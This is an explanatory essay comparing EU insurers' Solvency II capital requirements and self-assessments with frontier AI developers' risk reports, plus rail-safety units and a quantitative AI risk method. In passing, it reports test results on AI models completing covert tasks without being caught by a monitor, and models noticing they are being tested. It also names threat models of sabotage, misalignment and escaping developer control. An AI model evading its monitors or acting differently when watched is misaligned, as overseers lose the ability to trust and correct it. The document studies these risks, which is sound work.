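# What a capital requirement does in insurers' self-assessment, and what could do it for catastrophic AI risk

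## How insurers and AI developers assess their own risks

A capital requirement is the amount of money that the law obliges a financial firm to keep available in case of losses. For insurers in the European Union, the requirement comes from Solvency II, the supervisory regime in force since 2016. Under Solvency II, an insurer calculates the required amount and also writes its own assessment of which risks it runs and how much money it needs to cover them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to publish self-assessments too. These address the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, but no law sets a figure to compare them with.

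### The insurer's balance sheet and the ORSA

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. Its assets are mostly bonds, shares and property, and its liabilities are mainly the money it expects to pay policyholders, called technical provisions. Own funds are the insurer's assets in excess of its liabilities, plus certain other items that can absorb losses. If a storm brings more claims than the insurer expected, or its investments lose value, own funds shrink but policyholders still get their money. Once own funds run out, policyholders bear any further losses.

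The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the amount of own funds an EU insurer must hold to survive a year so bad that a worse one should come only once in 200 years. The insurer calculates it with either the standard formula, which the law sets for all insurers, or its own internal model, which its supervisor must approve. The Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is lower than the SCR, and an insurer that falls below it stands to lose its licence unless it recovers quickly.

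Article 45 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the law that created Solvency II, requires insurers to carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). The ORSA must cover at least three matters. The insurer estimates its overall solvency needs, given its particular risks, risk tolerance limits and business strategy. It checks that it complies continuously with the capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions. It also assesses how far its risk profile departs from the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR).

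Unlike the SCR, the estimate of overall needs covers long-term risks as well as those of the coming year. The insurer's risk management must also deal with risks that the SCR calculation omits or captures only in part. Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2016), which applies a version of the same regime, lists reputational damage and strategic errors among the risks that a firm should discuss even though it cannot quantify them. It also wants firms to run reverse stress tests, in which a firm defines what would count as the failure of its business and then works back to the events that could cause it.

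A hypothetical insurer has assets of €1,000 million and liabilities of €800 million, so its own funds are €200 million. The standard formula gives it an SCR of €120 million. But the formula has to suit insurers across Europe, and this one mostly covers houses along a single stretch of coast, where one storm could hit a large share of its customers. In its ORSA, the insurer concludes that it needs €150 million. The supervisor can then see that the insurer's own estimate is €30 million above the SCR, and why. If the insurer had concluded that it needed only €70 million, it might have been right, but it would still have had to hold €120 million and explain which of the formula's assumptions did not fit its business.

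That last point rests on Article 45(7), under which the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". The SCR can change only by routes set out elsewhere in the directive, such as a capital add-on, which is an extra amount that the supervisor imposes. An insurer therefore cannot lower its requirement by writing an optimistic assessment. The separation plausibly protects the assessment as well, because if an honest estimate of €150 million automatically became the new requirement, the coastal insurer would have a reason to estimate €120 million instead.

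The SCR therefore serves as an anchor, an outside figure against which a reader can check a firm's assessment of its own risk. It is only partly an outside figure for an insurer with an internal model, which produces much of the number itself. But the law defines what the model must calculate, the supervisor approves the model, and Article 45(3) requires the insurer to convert its internal risk numbers into the measure that the SCR uses. An anchor may not reflect a firm's true risk. In the example, the insurer thinks the SCR is too low, but the SCR is still useful because the insurer has to say so and explain why.

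The Prudential Regulation Authority says in its guidance that a firm should report its solvency capital requirement and minimum capital requirement together with its own view of capital, justify the size of its capital buffer, set out a plan in case it breaches the required level, and explain any deviation from the standard formula or the internal model. A firm that uses the standard formula must also conclude whether the formula suits its business. The board must sign off the assessment.

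Insurers send the results of each ORSA to their supervisor, but they don't have to publish them. Article 51 requires them to publish a yearly report on their solvency and financial condition, which includes the amount and quality of their own funds, the SCR, the MCR, and any breach of the MCR or significant breach of the SCR, even one they have since corrected. An outsider can therefore see the SCR and the funds the insurer holds against it without seeing the self-assessment.

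A reform will widen the ORSA from 30 January 2027 at the latest (Deloitte, 2025). Insurers will then have to consider developments in the wider economy and financial markets, as the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) explains, and supervisors will pass the results to the authorities responsible for financial stability. According to Forvis Mazars' *The Solvency II revision*, insurers will also have to consider climate risk, and most will continue to produce an ORSA every year, while eligible small ones may do so every two years. The ORSA will still not be a method for setting the SCR.

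### Frontier safety frameworks and risk reports

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. These policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

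Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. It therefore protects the model against theft and runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also restricts who can be exempted from the classifiers and pays outsiders to look for ways around them.

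Anthropic reports its findings in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with each new model and describes its capabilities and safeguards. A risk report is written as an argument and assesses the risk that all of the company's models pose with safeguards in place. In the *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the chapter on sabotage opens with a threat model, which is an account of how the harm could come about. It then describes the models concerned and makes numbered claims, each with evidence such as experience with earlier models and findings from tests before release. The 186-page August edition has three threat models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a guide for readers, lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not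 intend. According to the guide, Anthropic has worked out the misalignment threat model most formally.

Much of this would be familiar to an insurance supervisor. Like an ORSA, a risk report gives an overall judgment of risk in light of the firm's own business. A developer can also check whether it has kept to its own rules, and may find that it has not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, drawing on the August report, that classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

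The remaining task in Article 45, judging how far an insurer's risks depart from the assumptions behind an outside calculation, has no counterpart at Anthropic because nobody outside the company has made such a calculation for it. Anthropic does keep a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, but both regimes leave it to the developer to define the thresholds it applies to itself.

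### From "very low" to "low"

The practical difference shows in Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, which changed in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for the later reports, rated the risk very low, though not fully negligible. The February 2026 report kept that rating. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in July it applied the same judgment to Opus 5. It raised the rating to low in the risk report it published on 14 August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the same rating.

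Anthropic said it changed the label because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had come to light and left it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. This is defensible, since a firm that has just learnt of unexpected conduct should trust its own reasoning less. But it makes the labels hard to interpret, because Anthropic had kept the label in April despite judging that the risk had risen, then changed it in August despite thinking its arguments had probably held up.

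Neither word came with a probability or a period of time. The description of the event also changed slightly. In July Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions by its models substantially enable; in September it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm" that misalignment causes, though it may have meant the same thing by both. By contrast, if an insurer's SCR rises from €120 million to €150 million, a reader knows that the event is still a 1-in-200 year and can ask which risk accounts for the extra €30 million.

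A reader could check the change from "very low" to "low" against Anthropic's earlier ratings, among other things. Anthropic also relies on its earlier assessments. It issued no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay by an outside reader, questions the resulting "very low" rating because the behavioural metrics may not measure what they are meant to measure, models can notice that they are being tested, and the judges that grade them are similar models. Comparing self-assessments over time can reveal a trend, but not an error that they all share.

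The many available test scores are another candidate. LinuxArena, for instance, measures how often a model completes a covert task without being caught by a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings, but against the older, weaker monitor in use at the time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its present oversight than Mythos Preview had been on release. That may well be true, but no outside rule sets the success rate at which risk stops being very low, and Anthropic chose the monitor.

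Where Anthropic does set pass marks, it can also change them, which an insurer cannot do with the 1-in-200 standard. One test asks whether a model can design DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. In the July system card, "high concern" meant that a model evaded all screening methods for at least one of ten pathogens. In September it meant that a model met all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on all methods, which is much harder. The new wording may only correct the old, and the change did not affect the result for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, since neither reached even the "low concern" mark.

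Some scores also stop being informative as models improve. Anthropic once used a suite of research tasks to rule out that its models could automate AI research, but it no longer relies on the suite because Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks. Its conclusion now rests mainly on its staff's experience that the model is not close to replacing them. It also relies on a combined index of benchmark scores, in which it saw no sign of further acceleration, and on internal measures, which did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of the company's progress. But Anthropic set the doubling threshold itself and publishes only part of the internal measures.

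Outside reviews are the closest thing to a check on these self-assessments. The bluntest is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which the research non-profit had access to unpublished material. METR did not think the section adequately supported Anthropic's February claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. An outsider can therefore dispute a self-assessment without giving a figure, but METR's objection left open how much higher the risk might be. Its later work on Mythos 5.1 lasted ten business days, concerned AI research rather than misalignment, and did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Readers therefore have Anthropic's reasons for moving from "very low" to "low", but no outside figure to compare them with.

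It may not be possible to put a figure in euros on catastrophic AI risks, and a measure in another unit might serve only one of the purposes of the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). The SCR gives insurers a common unit for adding up risks as different as storms, falling share prices and pensioners living longer than expected. The own funds held to meet it absorb losses. If an insurer's own funds fall below the SCR, both the insurer and its supervisor have duties to act. The SCR also allows comparison between firms of different sizes and lines of business. Because it is published, investors, insurers and rating agencies can use it to put pressure on a firm without waiting for the supervisor.

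## How a capital requirement turns different risks into one sum of money

Storms, falling share prices and bankrupt debtors are very different risks, but each would reduce an insurer's own funds. To calculate its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the insurer works out how much each risk could reduce those funds in a very bad year, then combines the results into one sum.

### A loss expected once in 200 years

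Article 101 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) sets the SCR equal to the value at risk of the insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Value at risk is the loss that a firm will stay within, with a stated probability, over a stated period. If L is the fall in own funds over the next 12 months, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which

P(L > x) ≤ 0.005

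A probability of 0.005 is 1 in 200, so if 200 insurers each held exactly their SCR, on average about one a year would lose more than its own funds. But a financial crisis might ruin several at once after decades without a failure.

The SCR covers policies the insurer has already sold and those it expects to sell in the next 12 months. For policies already sold, it covers only unexpected losses. If an insurer expects to pay €60 million on them, it has already counted that amount as a liability, so the SCR covers the risk that it will have to pay more.

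Value at risk is the loss at which the worst 0.5% of years begin, so it does not measure how bad those years are. Two insurers could both have an SCR of €150 million even if one would lose about €160 million in such a year and the other €600 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 0.5% of years, would be higher for the second insurer, but Solvency II does not use it for the SCR.

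### From separate shocks to one figure

For most risks, the standard formula specifies a severe shock meant to represent a 1-in-200 year. The insurer recalculates its balance sheet as if the shock had happened, so it does not have to estimate the probability of every possible loss. For mortality risk, the risk that more policyholders die than the insurer expected, the shock is an immediate and permanent 15% rise in death rates (Hausruckinger and Hanika, 2026, *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation*).

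Suppose a life insurer has assets of €1,000 million and liabilities of €800 million. It recalculates its liabilities with the higher death rates and finds that they rise to €812 million. Its assets have not changed, so its own funds fall from €200 million to €188 million, and its charge for mortality risk is €12 million. A fall in share prices reduces assets instead. The standard formula assumes a 49% fall in the riskier of its two main classes of shares, so an insurer with €50 million of them would lose €24.5 million. Both charges are in euros and represent losses of about the same rarity.

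The formula sorts these charges into five groups, or modules. Market risk includes changes in interest rates, share prices, property values and exchange rates. Non-life underwriting risk covers claims, including those from catastrophes, on policies such as house and car insurance. Life underwriting risk includes people dying sooner than expected, living longer than expected and cancelling their policies. Health insurance has its own module. The last module, counterparty default, covers the failure of firms that owe the insurer money, such as reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers.

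Adding up the charges would amount to assuming that every one of these disasters strikes in the same year. Annex IV of the directive instead combines them with a square-root formula:

Basic SCR = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ Corrᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ )

Here SCRᵢ and SCRⱼ are the charges for two modules, and Corrᵢⱼ is a correlation that reflects how far their losses tend to occur together. If the correlation is 1, the two charges add up in full. The directive sets the correlation at 0.5 between counterparty default and non-life risk, at 0 between non-life and life risk and between non-life and health risk, and at 0.25 for every other pair. The 0.5 plausibly reflects reinsurance, because a storm that brings an insurer heavy claims may also ruin the reinsurers that should help pay them.

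Suppose an insurer has charges of €100 million for market risk, €80 million for non-life risk and €20 million for counterparty default. The formula squares each charge, then multiplies the charges in each pair by each other and by their correlation. It counts each pair twice because it takes the charges in both orders.

| Part of the sum | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 100 × 100 | 10,000 |
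| Non-life risk | 80 × 80 | 6,400 |
| Counterparty default | 20 × 20 | 400 |
| Market and non-life | 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 80 | 4,000 |
| Market and default | 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 20 | 1,000 |
| Non-life and default | 2 × 0.5 × 80 × 20 | 1,600 |
| Total | | 23,400 |

The square root of 23,400 is about 153, so the insurer's Basic SCR is €153 million. Simple addition would have given €200 million. The €47 million difference is the benefit of diversification, or holding risks that are unlikely to go wrong together. If all the correlations were 0, the result would be about €130 million.

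The insurer then adds a charge for operational risk, which covers failures of its own staff, processes and systems, as well as legal risks. For most business, this charge depends on the volume of premiums and technical provisions and cannot exceed 30% of the Basic SCR, or about €46 million here. The formula makes no allowance for diversification when adding this charge, so a charge of €10 million would bring the total to €163 million.

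The last step adjusts for losses the insurer can pass on. It may be able to cut future bonuses it has not guaranteed to policyholders, and a large loss can reduce the tax it expects to pay later. If these effects reduce the requirement by €13 million, the final SCR is €150 million.

Because the charges are all sums of money, an insurer can also compare ways of reducing its risk. Suppose it buys reinsurance that cuts its non-life charge from €80 million to €50 million. Its charge for counterparty default rises from €20 million to €30 million because it now depends more on its reinsurers. Under the formula, its Basic SCR falls from €153 million to about €137 million. The insurer can compare this saving of about €16 million in required capital with the price of the reinsurance. Without a common unit, it couldn't weigh the reduction in storm risk against the added risk of a reinsurer failing.

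The square-root formula is exact if losses follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, and the charges measure losses relative to their average. Many insurance losses do not follow this distribution. Catastrophes produce far more extreme losses than a bell curve would, and risks that seem unrelated in ordinary years can cause losses together in a crisis. The directive partly allows for this, because Article 104 requires the correlations and the charges together to produce a 99.5% standard overall. Lawmakers therefore chose the correlations to reach that target, and an insurer could not confirm them just by measuring how its losses moved together in the past.

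### What makes the conversion possible

The method depends on several features of the insurance business. The first is that the losses it measures fall on the insurer's own balance sheet. If a storm destroys uninsured houses, the insurer owes the owners nothing, so its SCR does not include the damage. This suits a law meant mainly to protect policyholders, who need to know whether the insurer can pay them. A catastrophe that an AI model helped cause would mainly harm people outside the company that built the model, and the same calculation for that company would include only what the company had to pay or lost in value.

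Insurance contracts also turn events into money. If someone with a €200,000 life policy dies, the insurer owes €200,000, and nobody has to decide what the person's life was worth. The cost of repairing a damaged house is less certain in advance, but it is known once the repairs are billed. The insurer may not know how many people will die or how many roofs will blow off, but it has already agreed with its customers how to turn each event into euros.

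Insurers can then use market prices and claims records to estimate how large the losses might be. The recitals of the European Union's directive, which give the reasons for the law, call for an economic valuation of the whole balance sheet that makes the best use of financial market information and generally available data on insurance risks. Shares and government bonds have market prices, but insurance liabilities usually do not, so the directive values them at what an insurer would have to pay another insurer to take them over. Where market prices are unavailable, as they may be for payments due many decades from now, insurers can extrapolate from the prices that are available.

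Claims records are plentiful for car accidents and deaths, but even a long record may contain little evidence about extreme years. If each year independently has a 1-in-200 chance of being that extreme, a 50-year record has only about a 22% chance of including such a year. The shocks are therefore partly extrapolated from less severe years. A figure such as €153 million looks precise, but the estimates used to calculate it are much rougher.

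The charges are comparable because they all use the same one-year horizon. Adding a 1-in-200 loss over one year to a 1-in-200 loss over 30 years would produce a sum with no clear meaning, because the two are different standards. The calculation still includes claims payable after the year ends. In the mortality example, the insurer assumes that death rates rise today and stay higher, so the €12 million includes the extra cost of claims for decades. That figure leaves out the chance that death rates rise again next year.

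Under Article 122, insurers may use a different period or risk measure in their own internal models, as long as they can use the results to calculate an SCR that protects policyholders equally well. An insurer might simulate thousands of possible years and read the 99.5% loss directly from the results.

### Checking the figure against experience

If an insurer went ten years without a loss above its SCR, it and its supervisor would learn very little about whether the SCR was right. If the SCR is exactly right, the chance of ten such years is 95%. If it is much too low, and the true chance of a loss above it is 1 in 50 each year, the chance of ten such years is still 82%.

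The directive checks the 1-in-200 figure indirectly. An internal model must forecast the probabilities of different outcomes, including ordinary ones, and Article 124 requires insurers to test the forecast regularly against their losses and other new information. If a model puts the chance of a loss above €20 million at 1 in 5 each year, the insurer should expect about four such losses in 20 years. Ten would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. A model that passes this test could still be wrong about the most extreme years, but if it fails, the supervisor has little reason to trust its 1-in-200 figure.

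Article 123 adds a check known as profit and loss attribution. At least once a year, the insurer reviews why each major part of its business made or lost money, and shows how the risk categories in its model explain the result. Suppose its house insurance business loses €12 million. If the insurer can trace €9 million to storms and €2 million to interest rates, and its model includes both risks, the model accounts for nearly all of the loss. If the model explains only €4 million, it may be missing an important risk. The insurer can run this check even in years when nothing extreme happens.

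The insurer must also test how much its SCR changes when it alters the model's main assumptions, and it must document when the model does not work well. Supervisors can have it run the model on a benchmark portfolio (a standard set of assets or policies) and use outside data in place of its own. A model that gives an unusually low figure for the same portfolio will then stand out. If the model stops meeting the required standards and the insurer fails to carry out its plan to fix it, the supervisor can make the insurer return to the standard formula. The insurer also needs approval for any major change to the model, so it cannot lower its SCR by redesigning the model on its own.

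These checks on models cover a large part of the market. Hausruckinger and Hanika report that 31 insurance groups and 148 individual insurers used internal models at the end of 2023, and together accounted for more than half of the premiums in the European market. Own funds also depend on insurers' estimates of what they owe policyholders. According to the law firm Skadden, insurers validate these estimates every year, mainly against experience, and their actuaries compare them with what happened.

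An insurer that uses the standard formula has no model of its own to test, only its judgment in the ORSA about whether the formula suits its business. If the formula fits badly, the supervisor can require the insurer to replace some of the settings with its own figures or to use an internal model. But if the formula is wrong, every insurer that relies on it may be wrong in the same way, and correcting the formula can take years.

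For example, the period of negative interest rates exposed weaknesses in how the formula treats interest rate risk. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which amends Solvency II, requires the calculation to reflect the risk that rates will fall further even when they are already low or negative. Member states have until late January 2027 to bring their laws into line, about 11 years after the original law took effect.

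The same reform sets a 22% shock for shares that insurers hold for the long term, subject to certain conditions. This would cut the charge on the €50 million shareholding in the earlier example from €24.5 million to €11 million. The reform also widens an adjustment that raises the shock after share prices have risen and lowers it after they have fallen, so that insurers do not have to sell during a crash. The adjustment can now move the shock by up to 13 percentage points either way, instead of 10, so a 49% shock could range from 36% to 62%. The law firm Ashurst reports that the detailed rules accompanying the reform will also revise the correlations within market risk. The reform keeps the 1-in-200 standard.

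There is a reasonable argument for the lower charge on long-term shares, since an insurer that can wait for prices to recover may not need to sell at the bottom. But according to the recitals of the 2025 directive, lawmakers also wanted insurers to put more long-term money into European companies. They expected that the changes might reduce the SCR, and urged insurers to consider investing the freed-up capital in the economy rather than paying it to shareholders or managers. An insurer's SCR could therefore be lower in 2027 than in 2026 even if its business hasn't changed.

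### Risks that the figure leaves out

Article 101 requires the SCR to cover all *quantifiable* risks. Its definition of operational risk excludes reputational damage and the risks of strategic decisions, such as expanding into a market the insurer doesn't understand. Recital 29 states that some risks "may only be properly addressed through governance requirements" rather than through the SCR. Governance here means how an insurer is run, including who checks its decisions and whether its risk managers and auditors can do their jobs.

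Even where the standard formula includes a charge for a risk, the charge may not measure that risk very closely. Two insurers with the same volume of business could have the same charge for operational risk even though only one has well-protected computers. A supervisor can respond with a capital add-on. Hausruckinger and Hanika mention that in 2023 the German supervisor imposed one on the life insurer Signal Iduna because of deficiencies in its cyber and IT security. The add-on attaches a sum of money to weak security, but the sum comes from the supervisor's judgment of how the company is run, not from the standard formula.

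Hausruckinger and Hanika examine the problem more broadly by comparing European and American insurance rules and reviewing the documents behind the 2025 reform. They focus on emerging risks, which are new or changing risks whose likelihood and effects are still very uncertain. They conclude that capital standards are "inherently limited" in capturing such risks because the standards deal with quantifiable risks and rely on shocks and other settings derived from historical data. They base this conclusion on how the rules work, supported by examples and earlier research, and do not test statistically how often capital requirements miss new dangers.

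As of 2025, neither the European nor the American standard formula had a module for cyber risk. Cyber losses fall under more general categories, and Hausruckinger and Hanika cite research finding that the resulting requirements tend to be too low, especially for insurers with small cyber portfolios. Cyberattacks can cause a few enormous losses and hit many customers at once, for instance when a cloud provider fails. Climate change poses a different problem, because much of the damage may come long after the SCR's one-year horizon.

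Regulators tend to add new risks to a formula after the danger has become obvious. Hurricane Andrew hit American insurers in 1992, but the American formula for property insurers gained a category for hurricanes and earthquakes only in 2017. Europe's insurance authority, EIOPA, has moved earlier on crypto-assets such as bitcoin. It has proposed that insurers hold capital equal to the full value of any they own, with no allowance for diversification. Assuming a total loss avoids the need for a long price history. This works because an insurer that buys €5 million of bitcoin cannot lose more than €5 million on it, but it would be much harder to apply to a liability with no clear upper limit.

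An insurer with an internal model can add a new risk to it, subject to its supervisor's approval, before lawmakers change the standard formula, but it needs data or assumptions that it can justify to the supervisor. For risks that are hard to quantify or slow to materialise, the recitals of the 2025 directive point to the ORSA instead. Insurers with a material exposure to climate change will have to analyse long-term climate scenarios in their ORSA, although small and non-complex insurers are exempt.

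The evidence on whether insurers use the ORSA in this way is mixed. In a 2016 survey of 80 Spanish insurers, cited by Hausruckinger and Hanika, about 72% saw great value in the ORSA for their risk culture and decisions. But in a survey published in 2015 by the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, 77% of companies reported that the ORSA had little or no effect on how they assessed whether they had enough capital, and 84% reported little or no effect on how they allocated capital within the business. Both surveys rely on the companies' own accounts and date from the first years of the requirement.

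More recently, supervisors obtained better assessments of climate risk, which the SCR captures poorly, by telling insurers what to examine, without first setting a capital charge for it. EIOPA had found that only a small minority of insurers analysed climate scenarios in their ORSAs, so in 2022 it published guidance on how to assess the risk. In 2024 it found that more insurers were analysing climate scenarios and that the quality and scope of their analyses had improved significantly.

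## Whether deaths, damage and probability can form a common unit for AI risk

An insurer can add up its risks because it can measure each as a loss in euros. A catastrophe that an AI model helped cause could kill people, destroy property, or both. To put these harms on one scale, someone would have to decide how much property damage is equivalent to one death. They would also have to estimate how likely each event is, because an unlikely but enormous catastrophe can matter more than a likelier small one.

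### Laws that set deaths beside dollars

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses both deaths and dollars to define catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

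An amendment gave New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* the same thresholds. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, a rate that neither law states. An earlier version of SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people with the same $1 billion, which implies $10 million a person. New York's law also began at 100 people, as the news site PYMNTS reported. Both states later halved the number of people but kept the dollar figure, which doubled the implied rate. Lawmakers probably chose each number separately,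 as a mark of what counts as a catastrophe, and did not intend an exchange rate.

The choice between the two rates could change which risk looks worse. Suppose a developer expects one risk to kill or seriously injure 300 people and another to cause $5 billion in damage. At $20 million a person, the damage is equivalent to 250 casualties, so the first risk is worse. At $10 million, it is equivalent to 500, so the second is worse.

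The laws avoid this problem by never adding the two kinds of harm together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds, even though it would be equivalent to 85 deaths at $20 million per death. The definition also gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. New York's law does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage to property, but an insurer that held those shares would have to count the loss in full.

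The definition doesn't include a probability either, only the words "foreseeable and material", but it describes an event clearly enough for a developer to estimate one. A company could publish its estimate of the chance that, within the next year, one of its models will contribute to an incident above either threshold. Neither law requires this, though it would be more informative than Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low".

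### Fatalities and weighted injuries on British railways

Members of the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the safety body for Britain's railways, measure harm in fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI), a unit that does not depend on money. The glossary in RSSB's *GB mainline railway* gives the current weights.

| Harm | Number that counts as one FWI |
|---|---|
| Death within a year of the accident | 1 |
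| Specified injury to a worker on duty, such as a broken leg or an amputation | 8 |
| Injury that sends a passenger or other non-worker from the site to hospital | 40 |
| Other injury, or shock, that keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days | 100 |
| Less severe injury or shock | 1,000 |

Suppose a railway had one death, 16 specified injuries, 80 passengers taken to hospital and 500 less severe injuries in one year. Its total would be 1 + 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 FWI.

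RSSB calculates risk by multiplying how often an event happens by how much harm it does. A derailment that would cause 40 FWI and happens once in 20 years on average adds 2 FWI a year, as do 2,000 falls a year on station stairs that each cause a minor injury. FWI thus puts rare disasters and daily accidents on one scale, as an insurer's capital calculation does with euros. For example, a chart on RSSB's page about track workers shows a total risk of 10.56 FWI a year, divided among hazards such as slips, manual handling, road accidents and trains striking people.

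The frequencies come largely from safety events that train companies and the track owner report to a shared national database. RSSB's Safety Risk Model uses these records to cover 120 hazardous events, according to *Causal Modelling of Lower Consequence Rail Safety Incidents*. Minor accidents happen often enough for analysts to track the overall risk and its trend directly. Train collisions are too rare for that, so the model relies on expert judgement for part of the calculation.

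Rail's unit therefore rests on more than accident data. Taig and Hunt, consultants who reviewed the risk models of RSSB and London Underground in 2011 and 2012, found that both combined safety records with predictive models and judgement. They also found that London Underground expressed its results as predicted loss of life, while RSSB used FWI. New Zealand has fewer accidents to learn from. For some events, its Ministry of Transport takes the frequency from its own records and the number of deaths per event from Britain's model, according to a ministry presentation.

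The weights are conventions, and RSSB can revise them. Under the previous set, ten major injuries counted as one death. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the weights changed on 21 January 2021, mainly to match the injury categories in national reporting rules. Such a change could make a railway look suddenly safer or more dangerous if it were unexplained, but it does little harm when published, because analysts can recalculate earlier years.

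Fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI) do not include damaged track or delayed trains. To compare safety with costs, the rail industry uses the value of preventing a fatality. If a new barrier would prevent 0.1 FWI a year, a company multiplies 0.1 by that value to get the yearly safety benefit in pounds. The industry publishes the value and revises it from time to time, most recently in the 2025–26 financial year, according to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. Lawmakers who wanted to add deaths to dollars in AI risk would also need to publish a value for preventing a death and revise it over time.

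People can agree on a unit and still dispute how to use it. British rail companies must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for the rail regulator and the track owner, Network Rail, cites a rule of thumb under which the cost may be twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. Arup found that Network Rail had no clear view of which factor to use, except at level crossings. The review also cites official guidance that society minds one large accident more than several small ones with the same total harm. But FWI counts a crash that kills 100 people the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each.

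### Estimating AI risk in six steps

Rail's approach can work for AI only if someone supplies the frequencies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do so in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, and don't measure the risk itself. A dangerous capability might lead to very little harm if few people want to misuse it, or to a great deal if it removes the only obstacle that had stopped people from causing harm.

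The method has six steps. Analysts first choose the scenarios that matter most, since nobody can model all of them. Each scenario specifies who attacks, what they attack and how. One might be criminal gangs using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against mid-sized companies.

Next, analysts break the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The probability depends on a chain of tactics, all of which must work. In an invented example, a gang has a 25% chance of getting into a company's network, a 40% chance of then spreading through it and a 50% chance of then locking the files. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of success.

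The third step is to estimate the baseline risk, meaning the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. If there are 50 gangs, each makes four attempts a year and each success costs $2 million, the baseline is

50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year

Fourth, analysts choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how much a model could help, such as its score on a hacking benchmark. Fifth, they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score. Suppose the experts think such a model would double the chance of getting in, to 50%, and attract ten more gangs. Each attempt would then have a 10% chance of success, and yearly damage would rise to 60 × 4 × 0.10 × $2 million, or $48 million. The uplift, or added risk from AI, would be $28 million a year.

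The last step deals with uncertainty. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values. Analysts can use the spread of results to make statements of the form "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in damage a year". For an insurer, the law fixes X at 0.5%, and the insurer works out Y.

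The spread can be very wide even when each estimate seems fairly good. If the experts are 90% confident that each of the four factors lies between a third and three times their central estimate, and their errors are independent and lognormally distributed (a common assumption for quantities that multiply together), the 90% range for the product runs from a ninth to nine times the central estimate. For the $20 million baseline, that is about $2 million to $180 million. The range is wider still if a shared mistaken view of attackers pushes all four errors in the same direction.

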